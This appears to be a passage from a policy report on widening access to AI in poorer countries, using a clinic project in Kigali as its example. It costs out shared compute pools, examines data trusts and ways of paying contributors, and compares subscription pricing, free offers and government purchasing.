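Lokmat Times (2026) puts India's count of "onboarded" chips at 38,231, and *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports approvals of 9.3 million GPU-hours. Running all the chips would use up those hours in about ten days. The government lists its 20 foundation-model projects separately, and they may well use far more, so the figures don't show whether the chips are idle or busy. veda.ng (2026), a personal website that tracks the scheme, couldn't find official evidence of use on the scale of the advertised total. "Onboarded" chips are those that providers have agreed to offer, and many of them may be in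 use by someone else.

The European Union is adding AI factories and, later, larger gigafactories to EuroHPC, its network of shared supercomputers. EuroHPC's sharing arrangement is useful to anyone planning a regional pool because it lets countries share capacity without building a single joint centre. Zachariadis and colleagues describe a common platform that gives researchers one login and manages allocations across machines in different countries.

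These programs do little for people in Kigali. NAIRR requires its researchers to be based in the United States, and British projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. Dennis and colleagues warn that pools concentrated in rich countries may deepen the inequality between countries. They mention proposals for regional "compute banks" in Africa. They also mention a $1 billion package for Kenya from Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42, including an innovation lab in Nairobi for local developers. The lab may well be useful, but it isn't a public pool with a right of access.

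Even rich countries' pools are small compared with those of the companies. CSET noted that Meta alone intended to have more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, about 64 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has and nine times India's total. Dennis and colleagues put the United States and China far ahead of every other country in computing resources. India's 38,000 chips are spread across 15 providers and don't form one machine, so they are consistent with the UN advisory body's finding that developing countries had none of the top 100 clusters.

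The gap will be hard to close by building more capacity. Britain plans to expand its shared pool of AI computing power twentyfold by 2030, but according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it grows twentyfold in under two years.

### Proposals for an international pool

People who call for a "CERN for AI" may mean a shared facility or a joint laboratory with its own research programme. In a shared facility, several states buy computing power together and grant time on it by agreed criteria. Dennis and colleagues suggest that these could include where applicants are and whether their work would benefit poorer countries. Ho and colleagues propose a joint laboratory, the "AI Safety Project", which would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models to work on reducing AI's risks.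 Its results could benefit everyone, but it wouldn't provide computing power to developers elsewhere, such as in Kigali. Ho and colleagues also worry that companies might not grant access to their models, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed.

A shared AI computing pool could accept contributions from countries the way CERN does. The computing grid that handles data from CERN's particle collider runs on capacity pledged by participating countries. It compares their machines using a standard test made of real experimental workloads, with results reproducible to within 1%. In an AI pool, France might pledge new chips and Kenya might pledge hours in a geothermal-powered data centre, and a common benchmark would determine the value of each contribution.

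Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would pool money and bargaining power more than chips. It would use funds from member states and development programmes to buy access from leading AI companies or pay them to develop what poorer countries need. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, similarly negotiates bulk contracts, including promises to buy products that don't exist yet. The Collaborative could also offer its technology as a reward for joining safety agreements. Ho and colleagues note that it would have to pay for education and infrastructure as well as access, and avoid spreading dangerous capabilities. They aren't sure it would be an effective way to promote development.

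This design has an advantage over a chip pool because nobody has to match the companies' spending on hardware, but its weakness is that the companies still control the models.

The global fund proposed by the UN advisory body is the proposal aimed most directly at countries with no compute, but it has made little progress. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists what the UN had done since the recommendation. The General Assembly had agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but the only financing item listed is the Secretary-General's report on financing options. Because the list includes no fund, a ministry in Kigali, for example, has little reason to include the fund's compute in its plans.

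### What 10,000 chips would cost and do

Suppose a group of African governments and donors wanted a pool of 10,000 chips, nearly twice as many as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or about £41,000 per chip if that sum covers the whole site. At the same price, 10,000 chips would cost about £410 million.

The chips will need replacing, so the group should spread their cost over a working life of, say, five years. For electricity, we can assume that each chip, with its cooling and share of the other equipment, draws one kilowatt around the clock, at 20 pence per kilowatt-hour. For operations, we can add DiRAC's non-electricity costs (£3.5 million a year) to NAIRR's user support budget ($7 million a year, or about £5 million).

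| Yearly cost | £ million |
|---|---|
| Chips, building and eventual replacement | 83 |
| Electricity | 18 |
| Operations and user support | 9 |
| **Total** | **110** |

The total depends heavily on how long the chips last. Replacing them after three years raises it to about £165 million, while keeping them for eight lowers it to about £79 million. Staff are the smallest expense, so spending less on user support saves little and risks wasting the rest of the budget.

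Renting might cost about the same. At India's average bid of ₹115 per chip-hour, running 10,000 chips for a year would cost around ₹10 billion (roughly £85 million). That average dates from early 2025 and includes slower chips, so it doesn't show that renting is cheaper, but it does suggest that a group without experience of running data centres loses little by renting at first.

The owned pool would cost £1.26 per GPU-hour if every chip were busy all year, £1.80 at 70% use, and £4.20 at 30%.

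The money would buy enough computing power to train a model of early-2023 standard in under three months, if the pool did nothing else. CSET calculated that hardware equal to 5,000 H100s would need 64 days at full speed to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The pool's 10,000 chips would need 32 days, or about 80 at 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for large training runs. If the compute used to train frontier models has kept doubling every five months since GPT-4, a current one takes about 500 times as much, and the pool would need about a century to train it.

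The same pool could support many projects that adapt existing models. At 70% use, it supplies 61 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 6,000 projects at the limit of Britain's entry route or about 120 on the scale of UK-LLM. UK-LLM, which builds models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and other British languages, has used more than half a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. A comparable project for Kinyarwanda would need about £900,000 of compute and a lot of Kinyarwanda text and speech.

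Running models takes less computing power than many people assume. If one chip, serving many users at once, produces 1,000 tokens a second from a medium-sized open-weight model, and an answer takes 500 tokens, each chip can give two answers a second. With demand averaging half of capacity, 10,000 chips could give a little under a billion answers a day, though a reasoning model that writes ten times as much before answering would cut this to under 100 million. The 1,000 clinics in Horizon 1000, asking 100 questions each per day, would need 100,000 answers. A single chip could almost manage that, and a dozen would easily cover busy mornings and breakdowns. Spending £110 million a year on a pool for the clinics alone would be absurd, so the case for it has to rest on the thousands of other projects that would use it.

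### How pools go wrong

Requests that exceed a computing pool's capacity don't prove that a much larger pool would stay full. In 2024, Canada could allot only 43% of the capacity researchers requested on its ordinary research processors (not GPUs). It then tripled that capacity, but requests rose by only about 10% in 2025, so it met 84% of them and formally allotted 59% of the machines, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025). The rest may still be useful to people without a formal award. But a designer who sees requests for twice the available capacity should expand in steps.

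Idle chips can also go unrecorded. Zachariadis and colleagues found that British facilities record occupancy, which is how much of the machine users have reserved, but not utilisation, which is how much of it is doing useful work. A pool can therefore report 95% occupancy while half the reserved chips do nothing. The study's first recommendation is to measure both.

Chips also go out of date. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of NAIRR's initial computing power, and its owners planned to retire it nine months after the pilot began. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues from this kind of waste that India, which spends more than 40% of its AI budget on compute, should spend that money on Indian-language data instead. Sahdev reasons that compute is the one input that gets cheaper without public help, and that nobody else will collect the data. This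 may be too strong, since Indian developers can't get enough chips this year at an affordable price.

The long-run fall in prices doesn't help a team that needs chips now, but it is a good reason to rent or to buy in stages. Teams can still use old chips to adapt and run smaller models after the chips become too slow for large training runs.

Well-connected users may take most of the computing time. In March 2026, 78 of the 190 projects India had approved belonged to government bodies, and 46 to start-ups and small firms. India selected only 12 start-ups from more than 500 proposals for foundation models in the first two phases, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that picking champions this way doesn't create an industry. These numbers aren't evidence of favouritism,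 since training a large model requires concentrating chips on a few teams. But expert review tends to favour people with a track record, and one award of the maximum size in Britain uses as much computing time as 140 of the largest awards on its entry route. A pool meant to spread benefits should reserve some time for first-time users. It should also publish its allocations, as NAIRR does by listing each project's leader, institution and resources.

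A pool in a country with few AI engineers may get too few capable applicants. Training more engineers is the obvious remedy, but they may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Access to good hardware gives some of them a reason to stay, but they also need salaries, so a pool for Rwanda would need to fund jobs as well as GPU-hours. A pool should start with only enough chips for the teams able to use them.

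Finally, Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that sharing compute could hurt the people it is meant to help. A leading company can't use chips that are in a public pool, and if frontier progress would have brought better medicines and cheaper software to everyone, slowing it would hurt Rwanda too. The length of the delay depends on the size of the pool. If all 10,000 chips came out of the 350,000 that Meta planned to have in 2024, Meta would lose just under 3% of its compute. A company whose compute doubles every five months would make up that loss in about a week. The delay would be shorter still for the industry as a whole, and a pool that rents chips nobody else was using would cause none. The objection would become serious for a pool large enough to compete at the frontier, which would have to take a substantial part of the world's supply. Even then, it depends on the benefits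 of frontier progress reaching poorer countries without help, and the widening gap in AI use gives some reason to doubt that they would.

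## Building a shared pool of training data

Teams sharing a chip have to take turns, but any number of teams can use copies of the same dataset at once, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. Most of the cost of a data pool comes at the start, when somebody has to collect and check the data. A donor can stop giving a university GPU-hours at the end of the month, but nobody can take back a dataset that others have downloaded, and withdrawing it doesn't erase what models have already learned from it. The people who run a pool therefore have to settle consent and price before the first release.

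### From recordings to a usable pool

The developers in Kigali should start from what their clinic assistant gets wrong. If it misunderstands patients who describe their symptoms in Kinyarwanda, they need recorded consultations with accurate transcripts, which would help much more than a million pages of government web text. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing data cheaply before buying a whole collection, by training small models on a sample, measuring the improvement and extrapolating. The developers should also keep some recordings out of training for testing, because a model tends to do well on examples it was trained on.

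Before consenting, a patient needs to know that a recording may train commercial models, that people abroad may download it, and that withdrawing later will affect only future releases. In 2017 the UK Information Commissioner ruled that patients of the Royal Free, a London hospital, "were not adequately informed" about DeepMind's use of their data. For the clinics, paying nurses and actors to play out typical consultations may be safer than recording real ones. The recordings would be less realistic, but they wouldn't put any patient's medical details online.

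The licence sets out what users may do with the data. Every copy has to include it, along with a record of who contributed and on what terms, but the licence is often missing. Jia and colleagues cite a review of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% left out licence information. When a licence was given, it was wrong more than half the time.

A public website is enough to host data that anyone may copy. Sensitive data can stay on the pool's own machines, where approved users run their training programs without taking a copy away. This arrangement suits fine-tuning on a small collection, and a public compute pool could supply the chips. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, consider the arrangement infeasible for training large models. A supplier that licenses data for training large models has to hand over a copy and can only punish leaks afterwards,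 though hidden marks in each copy would help show which customer leaked it.

Somebody then has to check the data for transcription errors, personal details, illegal material and data poisoning (examples planted to corrupt a model). Chan and colleagues would store dangerous material separately instead of deleting it, since developers may need violent images to build a filter that blocks them. They would also record the reason for every significant exclusion, because these choices involve value judgements.

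A sensible default for a Rwandan pool would be to let researchers and small local firms use the data for free and charge large companies a fee. A single fee for a finished archive is simple, but data gets old. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) describes a field experiment in which personalised news recommendations lost all their effect after a day and a half without fresh data. Language changes far more slowly, but clinics get new drugs and guidelines. A pool that charges for regular updates keeps some leverage over its customers after the first sale.

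### How much data a small language needs

*How Much Speech Data Is Necessary for ASR in African Languages?* (Akera et al., 2025) reports how well Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recognition model, performed after training on between 1 and 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda recordings. The model made fewer than 13 errors per 100 words with 50 hours of recordings, and fewer than 10 with 200 hours. The researchers also studied errors in Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, and traced more than a third of the worst cases to problems such as faulty transcripts. After the first few hundred hours, checking transcripts may do more good than recording more speech.

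African Next Voices is a rough guide to the cost. It recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. If the grant covered everything, an hour cost about $240, and 200 hours would cost a little under $50,000. Horizon 1000 has about that much for each clinic, and the recordings could serve every clinic where people speak the language. Medical speech is probably harder to recognize because of drug names and noisy waiting rooms, so the developers would need to run their own test before relying on these error rates.

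Language models need far more text than Kinyarwanda speakers have put online, but developers can train on a small collection more than once. Apple's *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that they can reuse scarce data 15 to 20 times if they mix it with plentiful general text, although the data becomes less useful with repetition.

### Open datasets and data trusts

The simplest design is an open dataset, which anyone can download. Nobody has to bill users, and a two-person start-up can use it without a lawyer. The best-known examples are Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and LAION-5B, a collection of images with captions. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) points out that the people who wrote the pages or took the photographs often gave no explicit consent and received no payment. A new language collection can avoid that by paying speakers for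 their time and then publishing the result. If Google uses it to improve its own Kinyarwanda products, the speakers still gain, although Rwanda remains just as dependent on Google.

A data trust instead keeps control of the data and charges developers to use it. Chan and colleagues proposed a national public trust in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or Britain, whose trustees would manage the data for the public. The trust would scrape the web, invite users and paid annotators to add their own data, and license the collection to commercial developers for a percentage of the revenue from their models. The royalties might, for example, fund grants to artists whose work had trained an image model. Canada already does something similar with a levy on cassettes and CDs. Because the royalty is on revenue, a developer that sells at a loss would still pay it, whereas it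 would owe nothing under a levy on AI profits.

The difficulty is that a developer can scrape the same web pages for nothing. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping would be infeasible and would also harm researchers and archivists. They would therefore have developers promise, in return for incentives, to train only on the trust's data, and they suggest three ways to check the promise:

1. The trust plants secret pairs of prompts and replies in the data. If the finished model gives the secret replies, the developer used the trust's data.
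2. The developer hands over copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and the trust reruns some of the stretches in between to see whether its data alone produces the next copy.
3. The company that supplies the cloud servers compares a digital fingerprint of the model in use with that of the model the trust checked.

None of these methods is reliable yet. Chan and colleagues don't know whether anyone can plant pairs that are hard to find and don't hurt the model's performance. The reruns take a lot of compute and come with no formal guarantee against cheating. The fingerprint check fails if the developer runs the model on its own hardware.

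A trust for new Kinyarwanda recordings would find it easier to charge for access, because nobody could scrape them elsewhere. But it would have few customers, and any customer with a good substitute could refuse to pay. AI-generated data may become a substitute for many kinds of human data, so Chan and colleagues argue for setting up a trust early, while it still has bargaining power.

Without such a body to bargain for them, contributors appear to receive little from private data licensing. Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals, and only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data. The deals with published amounts totalled $677.3 million, but only one of the six revenue-sharing deals had a published amount, $2,500. Reddit earned $203 million from data licences up to early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Because 57 of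 the deals have no published amount, contributors may have received more than the public record suggests, but probably not much more.

Stronger copyright alone may not fix this. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models a market with many creators and one AI firm that must get permission from each. The firm's buying power keeps prices low, so creators put less effort into good work than would be best for society. The most original creators suffer most, and the market fills with similar material. A trust or union that bargains for many creators at once could raise the price. In the United States, it might first need protection from antitrust law, which generally stops independent sellers from fixing prices together. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) proposes an exemption like the one American farmers' cooperatives have had since 1922.

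### Paying by measured contribution

Bargaining sets a total price but doesn't determine how a trust should divide it. The textbook answer is the Shapley value, which bases each contributor's payment on the average improvement their data makes when it joins every possible combination of the others' data. An exact calculation for 20 contributors would take more than a million training runs, one for each combination. Approximations require less computation, but according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the value of adding a single work to a huge collection is often close to zero. All the works together are still indispensable, which is the best argument for paying groups.

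In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, Weyl and Castro Fernandez propose calculating payments for content from two things that developers already produce when they train a model. The first is the data mixture, the proportions in which the developer combines different sources. If the developer uses each news article five times and each social media comment once, it evidently finds the articles more useful, so the mixture would determine how to divide the payment among sources.

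Scaling laws determine the total. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how a model improves with more data and compute. The best-known one, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, is

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and the other letters are constants. DeepMind estimated β at about 0.28, so doubling the data cuts the last term by about 18%. Each doubling removes a smaller amount of error than the one before. As *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) notes, a law of this kind treats every sample as equally good, so it can't divide the money between sources without something like the mixture.

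In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model earns $500 million after running costs. Small training runs suggest that 10% more data would have raised those earnings by 2%, a ratio of one fifth. A simple rule from economics gives each input a share equal to that ratio, so data gets 20%, or $100 million. (The rule assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, neither of which describes AI very well.) The developer trained on 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats, so each million tokens of training earns $10.

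| Source | Tokens supplied | Times used | Share of training | Payment | Per million tokens supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 7 trillion | 1 | 70% | $70 million | $10 |
| Computer code | 1 trillion | 2 | 20% | $20 million | $20 |
| Books and journalism | 330 billion | 3 | 9.9% | $9.9 million | $30 |
| Kinyarwanda text | 1 billion | 10 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $100 |

The Kinyarwanda writers earn ten times the rate for web pages because the developer used their text ten times. But there is little of that text, so if 10,000 people wrote it, they get $10 each.

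The weakest step is setting the total payment. Scaling laws predict errors in a model's output, but somebody still has to estimate how much customers will pay for fewer errors. If data's share were 5% instead of 20%, every payment in the table would fall by three quarters. The total would fall by $75 million, which gives developers and contributors a strong reason to disagree about the estimate.

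Developers could also cheat. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) studies schemes that pay authors according to how strongly a measuring tool links a model's behaviour to their work. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a small model only on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, then altered it to shift the measured credit from the film to the play. Such an attack lets a developer pay an author less while keeping what the model learned from that author. The mixture seems harder to manipulate, because a developer who actually uses less of a source also loses some of the benefit. But the developer could lie about the mixture, so the scheme needs audits much like those of Chan and colleagues.

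The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects to collective licensing because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's output, and because the money would go mostly to large rightsholders that already have deals. Paying by mixture largely avoids the tracing problem, but the payments could still be concentrated, since a few big publishers may own much of the journalism in a mixture.

Dividing the money within a group is also difficult. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models two creators who sell their own work and also supply data to an AI platform. When the platform pays for data, both supply it, and the AI takes all of the weaker creator's direct sales. If the two split the AI revenue equally, the better creator is the more likely of the two to withdraw. Paying by quality fixes that, but it gives less to the creator who has just lost those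 sales. A pool meant to spread benefits widely might reasonably accept the equal split, even if it loses a few of its best contributors.

No AI company had adopted anything like this by 2026, according to RadicalxChange, although a memo circulated inside Anthropic in 2021 proposed giving data producers a share in the models they helped train. A company that pays for data is at a disadvantage if its competitors train on the same data for free.

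### What happened with genetic resources

Drug and seed companies have long profited from plants and microbes found in poorer countries. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty, a company that wants such material must get consent from the country it comes from, if that country's law requires it, and agree on terms for sharing the benefits. A company that takes samples of a Rwandan plant, for example, might have to pay royalties or do joint research with a Rwandan university.

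This works less well now that companies can download genetic sequences from open databases without handling the plant. In 2024 almost every country agreed to close this loophole with the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Companies that use genetic sequence data and exceed certain size thresholds should pay the fund an indicative 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A company with $1.5 billion in profit and $10 billion in revenue would pay $15 million based on profit or $10 million based on revenue. Half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities, as Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* explains.

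The payments are voluntary, and hardly anyone has paid. The fund aims to raise $1 billion a year, according to Devex's *The problem with zombie funds*, and its first contribution was $1,000. The Cali Fund's *2025 Annual Narrative Progress Report* (2026) reports that one other organisation intends to pledge. At the end of October 2026, Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) still described the fund as nearly empty. One reason companies give is that the rules are unclear, according to Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading*. Clearer rules would probably not be enough, because the databases are open to companies whether or not they pay, so a company gains nothing by paying first.

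AI developers have the same incentives with web data that is already public. The designers of a data pool should therefore make payment a condition of access, or get a government to require payment by law, rather than count on income from data that is already free.

### Who gains from the pool

The largest companies are likely to gain most from an open pool, because they have the most chips and customers. A start-up in Kigali would still have access to the same data, but the pool may help larger companies outcompete it. To limit their advantage, the pool could give local developers a year's head start or charge companies above a certain size. Exclusive deals would be worse for competition. According to ProMarket, licensing tends to concentrate the market when access isn't standardised.

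People without compute can't do much with 15 trillion tokens of web text, but a team with a handful of chips can fine-tune a speech model on a few hundred hours of speech. A small, well-checked collection for a particular use is therefore the better investment for a country like Rwanda. The Cali Fund's plans take the same problem into account. According to a guide from the Convention on Biological Diversity, the fund should also help countries build the capacity to analyse and store genetic data themselves.

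Contributors shouldn't depend on royalties that may never arrive. A project can pay speakers and transcribers a fair wage on the day they work and put any later royalties into a common fund for new recordings, which avoids the expense of sending thousands of people a few dollars each. Payments also shouldn't be so large that poor patients feel they can't refuse to contribute data.

A privacy breach is harder to repair than an unfair price. A voice can identify a speaker even when the transcript contains no name, and a rare illness can identify a patient in a small village. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so keeping the original files private doesn't fully protect people. These risks are another reason to prefer acted consultations, or to keep real ones on secured machines and check any model trained on them before it leaves those machines.

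Chan and colleagues worry that companies will lobby or corrupt the trustees of a data trust, and that a government which pays for the trust may demand its data for the intelligence services. They suggest funding the trust partly from its own royalties and setting strict rules on trustees' conflicts of interest. A small language trust may never earn enough royalties to help fund itself, so its donors should probably commit to several years of running costs at the outset and give the speakers' representatives a veto over new uses of the data.

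## Making AI systems cheaper and easier to obtain

Most people who stand to gain from AI, such as nurses, will never train a model, so they can't do anything with a folder of Kinyarwanda recordings. They need a working system they can afford, and some assurance that the supplier won't raise the price or close their account a year later.

### Who pays for cheaper access

The simplest way is to offer a free tier, a limited version of a product that costs the user nothing. Most people who use OpenAI's products use the free tier, according to *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025). The company covers the running costs with money from investors, paying customers or advertisers.

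Differential pricing can raise a company's profits. Dennis and colleagues point out that Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud service vary their prices by country for this reason. A customer who would never pay the American price adds to profit at any lower price that covers the cost of serving them. AI companies have less room to cut prices than a film service does, because one more viewer costs almost nothing to serve, whereas a heavy user of an AI model can be expensive. AI companies could also charge customers in rich countries more to make up the difference, or let users bid for access above a low minimum price.

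With a public subsidy, a government or donor pays part of the bill for chosen users or applications. Either can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, such as a clinic assistant that passes a test in Kinyarwanda, and pay only if someone builds it. With a national licence, a government buys accounts in bulk from one company, for example for all its teachers. With export finance, a government lends money to foreign buyers of its own companies' products, or guarantees their loans. The buyer still has to repay the loan, so this helps a ministry that is short of cash this year more than one that could never afford the product.

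Developers can also release a model's weights, and researchers can look for ways to run models with less computing. Companies already have strong reasons to fund that research. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the chip designer Nvidia spent more than $8.6 billion on research and development in its 2024 financial year, so a few million dollars of public money would add little. The money might achieve more on problems with few paying customers, such as running a Kinyarwanda model on a cheap phone.

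| Means | Who pays | Who sets the terms | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier | The company, its paying customers or advertisers | The company | It tightens the limits or withdraws the tier |
| Differential pricing | The company, or customers in richer countries | The company | It raises the local price |
| Public subsidy | Taxpayers or donors | The funder, in negotiation with the company | The funder stops paying |
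| National licence | The recipient country's taxpayers | The government and the company, by contract | The contract expires |
| Export finance | The buyer, over time; the lender's taxpayers carry the risk | The exporting government | It refuses new loans or blocks the export |
| Open-weight model | The developer pays for training, the user for running it | The developer, through the licence | New versions stop, but existing copies still work |
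| Research on running costs | Companies and research funders | Whoever funds the work | Nobody can withdraw a published method, but companies may keep the savings |

### What a subscription costs now

Dennis and colleagues calculated that ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. They found no leading developer that scaled its prices to local incomes, and individuals at the time paid the same price for the leading subscriptions everywhere.

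That changed in August 2025, when OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India for ₹399 a month, a little under $5. By the following January it had reached 170 more countries. The plan costs $8 a month in the United States, and some other markets have local prices, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). It launched in Kenya at about $5, according to HapaKenya's *OpenAI launches affordable ChatGPT Go plan in Africa* (2025). TechCabal's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT’s cheapest plan to Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa* (2025) gives the same price for the plan's other early markets.

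The sum now looks like this, using the same income ceiling of $1,145 a year:

| Plan | Per month | Per year | Share of a $1,145 income |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $240 | 21% |
| ChatGPT Go, American price | $8 | $96 | 8% |
| ChatGPT Go, cheaper markets | about $5 | $60 | 5% |

These shares are minimums because $1,145 is the top of the low-income range. Where the average income is $600, the cheapest plan costs 10% of it.

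The drop from 21% to 5% also exaggerates the progress, because Go offers less than Plus. Go allows ten times as many messages as the free tier on OpenAI's faster model, while the models that reason at length come with Plus. In January 2025, people paid for Plus to get o1, the reasoning model of the time. A subscription that includes o1's successors still costs $20 a month, though they are much better models.

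The regional prices also don't follow incomes closely. Average income in the United States is around $80,000, so Go costs the average American about 0.1% of their income. To take the same share of a $1,145 income, the plan would have to cost 11 cents a month. On the assumptions used earlier for the 10,000-chip pool, that would pay for about eight short answers a day from a medium-sized model, with nothing left over for developing the model. It would pay for less than one answer a day from a reasoning model that writes ten times as much.

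The link can be weak. In South Africa, Go launched at R150 a month, nearly double the Indian price, according to Stuff (2025). Americans pay about the same as South Africans.

The price of AI matters much less to an institution such as a clinic than to an individual. In January 2025, a million input tokens and a million output tokens with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a total of $18 through the API. Dennis and colleagues put that at 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A clinic that asked 100 questions a day, with 500 tokens in each question and each answer, would pay about $27 a month, or $324 a year. Horizon 1000's $50,000 per clinic would cover that for about 150 years. Even with a reasoning model that wrote ten times as much, the bill would be about $2,750 a year, so the price of the AI is unlikely to be the reason if a scheme for clinics runs short of money.

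### India's free year

In India, AI companies competed to give their products away. OpenAI gave a free year of ChatGPT Go to anyone who signed up for its promotion from 4 November 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) described the offer as a bid for a market of 1.4 billion people. Google offered subscribers of Jio, the country's largest mobile network, 18 free months of its AI Pro plan, valued at ₹35,100, according to Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*. The AI search company Perplexity offered its Pro plan through Airtel, a rival network.

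The companies gained from this too. Perplexity is less well known than ChatGPT or Gemini, and Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the Indian digital policy publication MediaNama, said the offer would help it stay competitive and raise money. He pointed out in a Rest of World article carried by Scroll that Perplexity's valuation rose after the launch. Facebook had earlier run a similar scheme in India, Free Basics, which gave free access to a small selection of websites. The telecoms regulator ended it in 2016 by banning networks from charging different prices for different content.

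Then the terms changed. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would run ads on the free and Go tiers in India, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026). Jio had closed its Google offer to new users by mid-November, according to Chouhan's *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (2026). The first users' free year of Go also ended that month. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) reports that the plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels.

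At ₹399 a month, Go costs a little over 2% of India's GDP per person, a price many urban professionals can afford. The end of Google's 18-month offer will be a bigger shock, because the plan's stated value works out at ₹1,950 a month, or roughly 11% of GDP per person. The offer ends for the earliest users in spring 2027.

Subscribers who try to cancel ChatGPT Go may get an offer of ₹99 a month for three months if they complain about the cost in the cancellation survey and name Gemini as their alternative, according to Kanchwala in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*. This is differential pricing by willingness to pay, but it rewards people who know how to get a discount through the cancellation survey, and they aren't necessarily the poorest.

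India's experience doesn't transfer easily to Rwanda. Three companies competed for users in India because it is enormous, and Rwanda, with about 14 million people, is a much smaller market. A donor would waste money buying chatbot subscriptions for Indian students while companies were giving them away, but can't count on similar offers in Rwanda. If a company makes an introductory offer there, the government should get the later price in writing and insist that nobody is charged after the free period unless they actively agree. The number of people still using the product three months after the offer ends will then be a much better measure of success than the number who signed up.

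### Governments as buyers and lenders

Governments can negotiate better terms than individuals. In February 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement under which Estonia would give secondary school students and teachers ChatGPT Edu, a version for education, starting with the 10th and 11th grades. Paying for a limited group is much easier than paying for a whole population. Buying Go for every Rwandan at $60 each would cost about $840 million a year, nearly 17 times the total funding for Horizon 1000, and many of the accounts would belong to people with no internet connection. Accounts for 20,000 health workers would cost $1.2 million a year.

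The other terms of the contract matter as much as the price. If the government pays per person, the company earns the same even if nobody uses the product. Paying per active user gives the company a reason to train people and fix what puts them off. The government should also set the renewal price in advance and secure the right to move its data to another supplier, because it will have less bargaining power once every clinic depends on the system.

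Export finance for AI has been small so far. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI, or about $2 million a year. Dennis and colleagues expected the US government to be willing to expand such lending because it would help American companies compete with Chinese ones.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for particular countries, from chips and data centres to models and finished applications. The government gives the packages it selects priority for its loans, guarantees and other support. A complete package suits a health ministry that wants a working system but has few engineers to assemble one. It could also leave the ministry dependent on the same suppliers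 at every level, making any one of them expensive to replace. Before signing, the ministry should ask for a separate price for each part and compare the total, including interest, with what it would pay elsewhere.

### A "Right to AI"

OpenAI wants governments to go further and treat access to AI as a right. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) describes a "Right to AI" that would treat access as essential infrastructure, make it affordable and widely available, and provide training. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* lists schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities among the intended beneficiaries.

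The right would cover only some of what a company makes. The proposal, as quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, holds that taking part in the AI economy should depend on access to useful and affordable AI, not to the most powerful models. Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, had made the same distinction in August 2025. He compared AI to electricity and clean water, but he wanted to guarantee a baseline of free tools, not "unmediated access" to frontier systems, some of which companies hold back for security reasons.

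The comparison with electricity shows what OpenAI's summary leaves out. Where people have a working right to electricity, a regulator tells a utility which homes to connect and what it may charge, and somebody covers the loss on remote villages. The summary doesn't specify who would pay or a minimum quality of service. If the right to AI amounts to a free basic chatbot, most people with an internet connection already have it. It would mean much more if companies had to keep serving countries where they lose money, or if governments had to pay for the connection as well. Lehane's version also includes the freedom to switch suppliers and take one's data, which could be worth more to a clinic than a small discount.

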